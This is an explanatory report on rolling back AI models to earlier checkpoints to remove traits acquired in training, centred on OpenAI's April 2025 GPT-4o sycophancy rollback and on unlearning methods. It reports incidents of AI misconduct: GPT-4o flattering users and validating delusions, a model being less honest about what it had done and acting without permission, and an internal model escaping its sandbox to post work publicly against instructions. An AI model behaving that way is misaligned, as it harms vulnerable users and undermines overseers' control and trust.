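# Checkpoint rollback and archived reference models as corrections for traits AI systems acquire in training

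## Saved model states, acquired traits and the case for going back

Checkpoint rollback means replacing an AI model with an earlier saved copy of itself. Developers of language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, save copies at intervals during training, mostly to guard against crashes. If a model acquires an unwanted habit, its developer can restore a copy from before the habit appeared, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update to its GPT-4o model began to flatter users. Developers can also keep an old copy unchanged as a *reference model* and compare later versions with it or train them to stay similar to it.

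A habit of this kind is an *acquired trait*, a behavioural tendency that a model gained during an identifiable stretch of training. Whether rolling back to an earlier checkpoint removes it depends on when the model acquired it, which model states the developer saved, and where else the trait has spread since.

### How a trait enters a model

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its *weights* are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The same weights and the same text yield the same probabilities for the next word. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of data, measures the error, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves it slightly in that direction.

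The first and longest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model practises predicting the next word or word fragment across a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it on a smaller, chosen set of data. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on example answers written "by humans or existing models", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *reinforcement learning*, which comes next, the model writes several responses to a prompt, *reward signals* score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely. Separate signals may measure correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. Some developers use *preference training* on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected,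 for much the same purpose.

A model can acquire a trait at any stage of training, from the text, the example answers or the scores. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case of the third kind in unusual detail. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this signal tended to score answers with the creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction as in samples with it, although the developers had applied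 the reward only to the Nerdy samples.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear, can develop largely before preference training, though many researchers have blamed that stage because people who rate answers often favour agreeable ones. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on each of three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose makers had released a checkpoint after each training stage. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models had reached at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

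Their figures for the base models are harder to interpret. On a benchmark of advice questions, which counts replies that validate the user or avoid a hard truth, the base models scored between 41% and 53% and the finished models between 74% and 87%. But on a benchmark that counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, all three base models did worse than the finished ones (78.4% against 67.9% for OLMo 3). Returning to the base model would therefore reduce one form of flattery and increase another. The comparison is rough, because base models do not hold conversations well and the researchers had to discard their incoherent replies.

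Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided finer detail by testing 741 checkpoints from 30 *lineages* (chains of models linked by derivation). They showed the model a short moral story, wrote a verdict into the transcript as though the model had given it, and let the user disagree. They then measured how much the disagreement raised the probability of a reversal, compared with a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, this effect jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when data containing instructions entered the mix. The effect was already present in K2-Horizon 3.7B at the first checkpoint they could measure, whereas it was small in Apertus v1 8B until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, post-training (everything after pretraining) increased the effect in some and reduced it in others, and the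 median size of the change was 0.11.

Post-training did determine *which* questions a model gives way on. For Tülu-3 8B, using the model's own checkpoint after preference training to predict where the finished model would give way removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling model trained from the same base by another route removed 19%. Two versions with the same average score can therefore fail on different questions, so an old version's average score can't show that it is free of the trait. In this report, a *clean checkpoint* is one that lacks a specific trait on a specific test, and no checkpoint is clean in general.

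A model may acquire the capacity for a trait before it shows the trait itself. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo-3-7B for patterns of internal activity that, when strengthened, push a model toward traits such as sycophancy. The patterns formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished model. Their presence does not make every checkpoint sycophantic, but rolling back to one that isn't will almost never remove the capacity for sycophancy.

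### What a checkpoint contains

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. The weights are enough to run the old model, but resuming training as though it had never stopped also requires the training state, which only some checkpoints include.

The largest extra item belongs to the *optimizer*, the algorithm that turns measured errors into changes of the weights. In the notation of *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster saving, training step N has its own snapshot, made up of the model's parameters M^N and the optimizer's state O^N, and the step's update turns both into M^(N+1) and O^(N+1). The optimizer has a state because the usual algorithms have a memory. Adam, the most common family for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, of the recent gradients (the directions and sizes of the changes that would reduce the error), and v, of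 their squares. The update is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The size of each step therefore depends on the steps before it. If the averages are missing, training can resume with large spikes or noisy updates, as Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMTailor*.

Exact continuation also needs the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data, both of which the definition in *FastPersist* (2024) includes. Random numbers matter too, since they can decide the order of the examples. *CropCop* (2026), a much smaller project, gives one of the fullest lists of what to save. It trained a plant-health classifier on a service that limited session length. Its saved state held the model, the optimizer, the schedule, the random-number generators, the pass through the data, the position within that pass and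 a fingerprint of the configuration, so that an interruption could not change the experiment unnoticed.

A developer who restores a full saved state and continues with the same data, data order and random seeds will repeat the training that produced the trait. The full state is useful because the developer can change one thing, such as a reward signal, and hold the rest constant.

A full state is also large. Inkawhich (2018), in *Saving and Loading Models*, a guide to the PyTorch programming library, says a resumable checkpoint is two to three times the size of the model alone. Sun and colleagues put it at seven times or more for large language models. These models run at half precision, which takes two bytes per weight, but the training program also stores a four-byte copy of each weight and the two running averages at four bytes each, for a total of fourteen bytes per weight. A model with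 eight billion weights therefore takes 16 gigabytes to store for use and 112 to store for exact resumption. Saving took about 5% of the total time in one of Sun and colleagues' test runs and about 21% in another.

These costs push developers to save seldom and delete often. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes a training program that keeps every checkpoint by default, but users can set it to keep only the most recent ones or only the one with the best score on a chosen metric. Both settings make sense for crash recovery but can be the wrong choice for rollback, since the newest checkpoints are the most likely to contain a new trait, and a metric that rewards the trait will select for it. If only the weights are left, the optimizer restarts from scratch when training resumes.

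### Three places where a trait can live

The weights determine behaviour for a given input, but the input to a working assistant contains more than the user's question. The developer places instructions before the conversation, which the user usually can't see. Some products also insert stored notes from the user's past conversations, a feature called memory. The weights, instructions and memory together produce what the user sees as the model's character.

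The goblin habit was in two of these places. Part of it came from the Nerdy instruction, which told the model to be playful. Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026, which required no change to the weights. The rest of the habit was in the weights, and OpenAI had not removed it by the time it tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool. The company added an instruction to suppress the creatures, though such an instruction hides a trait without removing it. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back.

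There is little evidence on the role of stored memory. OpenAI reported that in some cases a user's stored memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Restoring old weights corrects only what is stored in the weights, so if a flattering version has saved a note that the user's business plan is brilliant, the restored version will still read that note as part of its input.

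### Inheritance between models

Traits accumulate because developers seldom build a new model from scratch. They start from a predecessor's weights or train new weights partly on a predecessor's outputs, and either method can pass on a habit. The habit of mentioning goblins spread through outputs: the models' own answers went back into the supervised fine-tuning data, where OpenAI later found many examples containing the creature words, and the next model was trained on them. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Unless someone notices a trait and works against it, each model passes it on, along with any new traits it has acquired.

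Developers do notice many traits. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a report in *Nature* on researchers who tested 20 newer models for 50 widely cited quirks of language models, using the original prompts. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after they were first described in print. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency to approve of users' preferences. The analysis had not been peer reviewed, and its sample is biased towards quirks that disappear, because developers have had ample chance to train away the well-known ones.

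In most animals, the cells that become eggs and sperm separate early from the rest of the body, so offspring rarely inherit changes the parent acquires during its life, such as a scar or a learned fear. AI models have no such separation, because developers build each new version from one that has already been through deployment, user feedback and repeated fine-tuning. An archived checkpoint provides some of this protection, since later training cannot alter it. But it protects only against traits acquired after it was saved, and the longer a developer waits to return to it, the more useful learning the return discards.

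### The argument in six premises

The case for rollback rests on six premises. Beside each stands what would make it false.

1. **The developer kept an earlier state.** False if the developer saved only the latest versions or deleted the old ones to free storage.
2. **That state lacked the trait.** False if the trait entered before the oldest surviving checkpoint, for instance in pretraining.
3. **The developer can identify that state.** False if no available test detects the trait, or if it grew too gradually to show where it began.
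4. **Returning costs less than the trait does.** False if the old version lacks skills, knowledge or good habits that matter more than the fault.
5. **Further training does not bring the trait back.** False if the data or reward signals that produced it remain in use.
6. **No copies of the trait survive elsewhere.** False if other models have already acquired it, for example by *distillation*, the training of one model on another's outputs.

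Rollback requires a surviving saved state that lacks the trait. If the old reward signals stay in place, rollback removes the trait only temporarily, and if other models also have the trait, it corrects only the model that is rolled back.

The fourth premise compares drawbacks, and those of a correction are often visible only afterwards. In late October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures, and its length-adjusted score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The update changed length and tone together, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the loss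 came from removing flattery. The new version still made fewer errors than the August model, so returning to that model would have reduced accuracy more than the update did.

Reinforcement learning also gives models traits that their developers want. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a broader run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of tests, including ones for deception and for gaming a score instead of doing the task. A checkpoint saved before such training also lacks these gains.

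In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model was less honest than its predecessors about what it had done and acted without asking permission. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train them with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. That amounts to going back to the end of pretraining and training the model differently from there. The plan assumes that the base model lacks the deceptive tendency and that the new rewards will not recreate it. OpenAI chose this plan before its investigation had found the cause of the behaviour.

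## The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version praised users and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, and in a longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the company's decisions in a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

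Some of the flattery was silly, as when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Other answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected users' reports, including one from a person who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. It is unclear from such reports how common these answers were, but OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

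### How the changes combined

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small adjustments separately, combining the promising ones in a single model and evaluating the result. The April version included new ways of using feedback, changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI concluded that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One of these changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is weaker evidence, since people also click it when an answer merely pleases them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

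Training changes that each look harmless can together lead a model to favor flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a mediocre poem. The primary reward signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 5 and 9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. The primary signal starts with 70% of the weight, and each of two training changes moves two percentage points to the thumbs signal. The frank answer scores higher at first (7.10 to 6.90) and after the first change (7.04 to 6.96), but the flattering answer scores higher after the second (7.02 to 6.98).

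| Weight of the primary signal | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (neither change) | 7.10 | 6.90 |
| 68% (one change) | 7.04 | 6.96 |
| 66% (both changes) | 6.98 | 7.02 |

With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher and training still favours it, but with both, the flattering answer scores slightly higher. Training repeats such comparisons many times over a long run, so even a small difference in score can produce a strong habit. OpenAI has not published its real scores or weights, and they may combine in a more complicated way.

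OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither post reports testing it by training the same model again without the thumbs data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a similar explanation, saying that teams inside the company found the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. It is less clear how new the thumbs data was. The May post describes an "additional" signal, whereas the first post mentions such feedback as something OpenAI already used to shape its models. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the May post (Willison (2025)), was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

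### Why the tests passed

OpenAI tested its updates with automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts and a trial with a small group of users. The automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but a sycophantic model can also harm users who have no bad intent. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for the trait in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

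The trial with users could not have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. In this A/B test, OpenAI gave some users a new version and compared their reactions with those of users on another version, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The version that employees called HH did best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But a model trained to earn approval will do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good.

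More frequent use was not good evidence of benefit either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation may exist because people who are already lonely or distressed use chatbots more.

Only the expert testers noticed a problem. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check" and found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Accounts differ on how clearly the team identified the fault. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.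 If they are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning before the release.

OpenAI released the update, HH, because users in the trial liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, including those involving personality, hallucination and deception, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.

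### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced a model with improved "intelligence and personality", but soon admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for lavishing praise. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) followed the complaints day by day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the model's hidden instructions, or *system prompt*, as a quick remedy.

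On Monday OpenAI began fully rolling back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Free users had the old version back overnight, and Altman said on Tuesday that paying users would get it later that day.

OpenAI acted quickly because users had complained loudly. Six weeks later, its own monitoring led to another rollback. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in June 2025 the company withdrew an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deployment. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. Such monitoring would probably not have caught HH, because excessive praise is not prohibited content.

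Notes that HH saved in users' ChatGPT memory may have remained after OpenAI withdrew it. The Decoder reported that the update had changed when and how GPT-4o saved these notes, and neither of OpenAI's posts mentions checking or deleting any. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed people who received answers of a kind the company now considered a safety concern, and the posts don't answer that either.

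### Instructions or weights

Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt, which OpenAI changed on Sunday night. An anonymous hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the change, and Goldman (2025) reported the wording in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. The old version instructed the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI has not confirmed the text, but Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer there, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

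As with the goblin habit, a new prompt could not remove what training had put into the weights, a point Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made at the time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman that a company that tells its model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". OpenAI replaced the weights a day after it changed the prompt and published no measurements from the time between, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

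In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to posts on X with antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. In its apology, xAI attributed the behaviour to an update to the code surrounding the bot rather than to the underlying language model. The update had been live for 16 hours and had brought back outdated instructions, which told Grok, among other things, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people who were "politically correct". xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by experiment, and it removed the outdated code.

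If xAI's account is right, its correction was much simpler than OpenAI's. Engineers can delete one instruction at a time, run the same model on the same posts and see which deletion changes the answers. Removing the line leaves the skills stored in the weights intact, and nobody has to choose which old model to restore. However, the account rests on xAI's own investigation, and the weights still matter, since a different model might have given harmless answers to the same instructions. The instruction to reflect a post's tone also closely resembles the one that Pliny reported for GPT-4o. Each model's behavior depended on whom it was imitating, which was a user who wanted praise in OpenAI's case and a stranger posting hatred in xAI's.

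### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored model, which its staff called GG, as having "more balanced" behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was already sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it anyway, because returning to a still earlier version would have sacrificed GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people a day were soon using GG again.

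Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it was the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024. The Times's account is more convincing because its late-March date for GG fits both the 27 March update described in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025) and OpenAI's own statement that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version". The confusion may have arisen because the November version was the last GPT-4o that OpenAI publicly labelled with a date. OpenAI promised that the March update would bring clearer answers, smoother coding and fewer emojis.

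GG may not have been the first sycophantic version either. In March, Altman and other executives received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If GG reached users only on 27 March, some of those emails were probably about the model before it. When a trait grows over several updates, no version is obviously the last good one, and finding where the trait began requires statistical tests across many checkpoints. OpenAI chose GG within days, before its release process included any test for sycophancy, so it could not have used such a test to check GG.

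The flattery therefore continued in a milder form. The Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The article does not sort these cases by model version, and a count cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, released in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI made this change by releasing a new model rather than rolling back further.

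### What outsiders could measure

There is little outside evidence on the rollback itself. Afterward, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether the reporter was a god (CNN, 2025). The model offered to explore the idea metaphorically but added that no evidence supported it literally. A single answer proves little because a model can respond differently each time. Three months after the withdrawal, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

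OpenAI's labelling also made later comparison difficult. In the company's *API*, which lets programs send requests to its models, the model used in ChatGPT was called chatgpt-4o-latest. That name always pointed to the newest version, so a researcher who used it in March and again in May would have tested different models. OpenAI removed the name in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that, at the time of its review, OpenAI had not released fixed, dated copies of GPT-4o's later versions. OpenAI may have kept private copies, but outsiders have no fixed copy of GG or HH to compare other models with.

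*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a more careful audit, compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. Another AI model played a troubled user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracies, mania and invented science. Two research assistants graded each reply for behaviours that included flattery, escalation and reinforcing delusions. In ChatGPT's ordinary interface, GPT-4o produced about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. The two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores), but the main findings held whichever grader the researchers used.

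GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, although OpenAI offered that API model so that developers could evaluate the chat version. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model twice, two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. If an audit finds a difference before and after a rollback, the cause could therefore be an unannounced change, or a difference between the API and the product, rather than the rollback.

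Rolling back to an older model might not have helped much. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured many models by release date and found that all of them gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic, but the upward trend since 2024 was small and not statistically significant. These results are of little use for comparing two versions of GPT-4o released a month apart, but they suggest that there was no sycophancy-free assistant to return to, so the realistic choice was between more and less sycophantic ones.

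### Who decides that a trait is a fault

HH did well on the measures OpenAI had chosen for its user trial but failed to meet the Model Spec. Users in the trial preferred it, but the company's testers were uneasy about it, and many of the most vocal users disliked it once it reached everyone. OpenAI gave the Model Spec priority only after public complaints. In its first post, the company proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only if people came to regret the flattery.

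Some users remained fond of the model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint among Reddit users. Within a week OpenAI had restored it for paying subscribers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style (OpenAI, 2026).

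The campaign to preserve the model used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts that used it between August 2025 and March 2026 and classified them with the help of a language model. People gave reasons beyond liking praise. They described working habits and relationships built up over long use, judged GPT-5 an inadequate replacement, and objected to how OpenAI had made its decisions. The sample includes only people who used the hashtag, so it shows why supporters wanted the model but not how many users agreed with them.

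These users' preferences deserve some weight. A person who writes better with one model than with another loses something when it is withdrawn, and an auditor's sycophancy score does not measure that loss. Warmth also differs from flattery, though a single reward signal may train both. But these users' approval does not show whether the model was sycophantic, because a sycophantic model learns to win approval. The Times reported that people prone to delusional thinking, who are also poorly placed to notice the effects of constant validation, are among those most vulnerable to it.

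OpenAI also had commercial reasons to listen. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had added a partial safeguard for people who stayed with GPT-4o. Turley had confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

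On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still selected it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates demand because free users could not select the model. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still represent hundreds of thousands of people. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o in their customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). After that date no ChatGPT plan offered it.

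## Restoring an earlier state and retraining from it

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o in April 2025, it changed which version answered users but not the reward signals that had produced the flattery. A full rollback can involve both replacing the deployed model with an earlier checkpoint and retraining. To retrain, the developer restores an earlier checkpoint from the training run, changes whatever caused the trait and trains forward again. Replacing the deployed model can take a day, while retraining can take as long as the original training took from the restored checkpoint onward.

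### Replacing the version in service

A popular assistant runs as many copies across many servers. To roll it back, the developer loads the old weights on some of the servers, along with the old version's system prompt and settings, and sends them a small share of the conversations. If the answers arrive at normal speed and without errors, the developer increases the share until the old version handles all conversations. The developer then removes the faulty version from the servers but should keep a stored copy, because investigators need it to find out what went wrong.

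Swapping in an earlier checkpoint affects only future answers. Conversations already under way still contain the faulty version's replies. The restored model reads them as its own earlier words, so it may continue in the same tone.

A swap also can't undo what a model has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. It found a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted its new training technique to a public contest on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

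### Restoring a training run

Going back within a training run takes five steps:

1. Choose a checkpoint from before the trait appeared, which may require tests on many of them.
2. Load its weights and, if the developer saved it, the rest of the training state.
3. Remove or change the cause.
4. Train forward to the point that the old run had reached.
5. Test the new model for the trait and for any abilities it has lost.

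Step 3 depends on what caused the trait. A developer can delete bad data or lower the weight of a faulty reward signal. Deleting data is simpler, because the developer can list exactly what to remove and researchers have worked out exact methods for removing it.

Those methods all need a saved state, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Machine Unlearning*. Each training step starts from weights shaped by all the earlier steps, so a single example influences every later update. The researchers knew of no efficient way to calculate that influence in a large network and subtract it. A developer who wants the model as it was before the example must therefore have saved a copy at that time or retrain from the beginning.

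### Shards, slices and saved states

Bourtoule and colleagues were concerned with privacy, because European law lets people ask a company to erase their data, and a model may have memorised it. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. They therefore set the strict standard that, after a removal, the distribution of possible models must be identical to the one that training without the example would have produced.

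Their method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated), splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. The models then vote on every answer. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, one removal takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining on all the data.

The developer also divides each shard into *slices*, adds them to training one at a time and saves the weights before each addition. Suppose a shard has four slices of 100 examples, and at each stage the model makes one pass through all the data added so far. The four stages process 100, 200, 300 and 400 examples, 1,000 in total. If the bad example is in the last slice, the developer restores the state saved after the third stage and repeats about 400 examples, which is 2.5 times as fast as restarting the shard.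 If it is in the first slice, the developer must repeat all 1,000.

The measured gains were smaller. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA removed eight examples from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 examples from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images in a thousand categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too little data. Starting the models from one already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but all 20 would then share any fault in that starting model.

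SISA is a poor fit for most acquired traits. Sharding helps only while the number of examples to remove stays below about three times the number of shards. If 60 bad examples are scattered at random over 20 shards, they land in about 19 of them on average, and nearly all the models need retraining. A habit learned from a common style of writing would come from far more than 60 examples. A language model split this way would also have to run 20 models for every answer. SISA remains in use for narrower tasks, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies it to networks that must forget a whole category of data.

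One variant of SISA reduces retraining by grouping the data that the developer predicts people will ask to have erased. Rollback in general could use a similar approach. A developer who is suspicious of a data source, such as answers written by an earlier model, could add it near the end of training, where removing it would require the least retraining.

### Replaying a run with the bad examples left blank

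Most developers of language models train one model on all their data, so they need a method that works on an ordinary run. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes one. Before training starts, the developer writes a complete plan of the run. To remove examples later, a program finds the earliest weight update that any of them contributed to and loads the latest checkpoint saved before that update. It then follows the plan again from there, replacing each removed example with a dummy text that doesn't count toward the error.

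The blanks keep every other example in its original place. Closing the gaps would move later examples into different batches and change the whole run. The method also adds up the errors in a batch instead of averaging them, so removing one example doesn't change how much the others count. In an average of four examples, removing one would raise each remaining example's share from a quarter to a third. If an update has no examples left, the program skips it, because Adam's running averages could otherwise still move the weights.

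For the replay to be exact, the developer must have recorded the following during the original run:

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Order and grouping of the examples | Each update depends on which examples it combines and on the updates before it |
| Random seed for each small batch | A different seed changes the random draws made in training |
| Learning rate for each small batch | It sets the size of the change to the weights |
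| Which small batches make up one update | Several batches may add up to a single change |
| Checkpoints with the optimizer's state | The running averages affect every later step |
| Software versions, type of chip and number format | They affect rounding, and small differences build up |

Apart from the checkpoints, these records take up almost no space. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the log and the list of examples took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But a developer who did not keep them can't reconstruct them later, so the method can't be used on a model trained in the ordinary way.

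Abdullah X tested the method on three models, each starting from published weights. On the largest, Pythia 2.8B, the program removed a random 5% of the 20,256 training examples. All 2,775,208,960 parameters of the replayed model and its optimizer state matched those of a separate run that blanked the same examples. The replay was also exact for a smaller Pythia model and for Llama 3.2 1B. When the program removed no examples, the replay reproduced the original run exactly.

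These tests were small by industry standards. Each ran on a single graphics chip, and the original Pythia 2.8B run took 53 minutes. Large developers spread training over thousands of chips, and the order in which the chips combine their results can also affect rounding. The paper does not show that exact replay works on that many chips. The two runs also shared most of their code, so a bug in that code could have gone unnoticed.

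Removing data exactly may not remove a behaviour either. The Llama model had trained on questions about invented authors, and the replay removed a tenth of them. The model scored almost the same before and after the replay on a measure of how well it knew the removed answers. The training may have been too light to teach the answers, but Abdullah X draws no conclusion because the experiment did not test the model before that training. A developer who removes data to correct a trait would still need to test for the trait.

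### What going back costs

Most of the work in a rollback is repeating training. For example, if a 100-day pretraining run saves a checkpoint at the end of each day and bad data enters on day 60, the last checkpoint without it is from day 59. A developer who discovers the bad data when the run ends has to repeat days 60 to 100, which is 41 days of training.

The number depends on when the developer discovers the problem and how far apart the checkpoints are:

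| Day of discovery | Saved daily | Saved every 7 days | Saved every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 61 | 2 days repeated | 5 days | 31 days |
| Day 75 | 16 days | 19 days | 45 days |
| Day 100 | 41 days | 44 days | 70 days |

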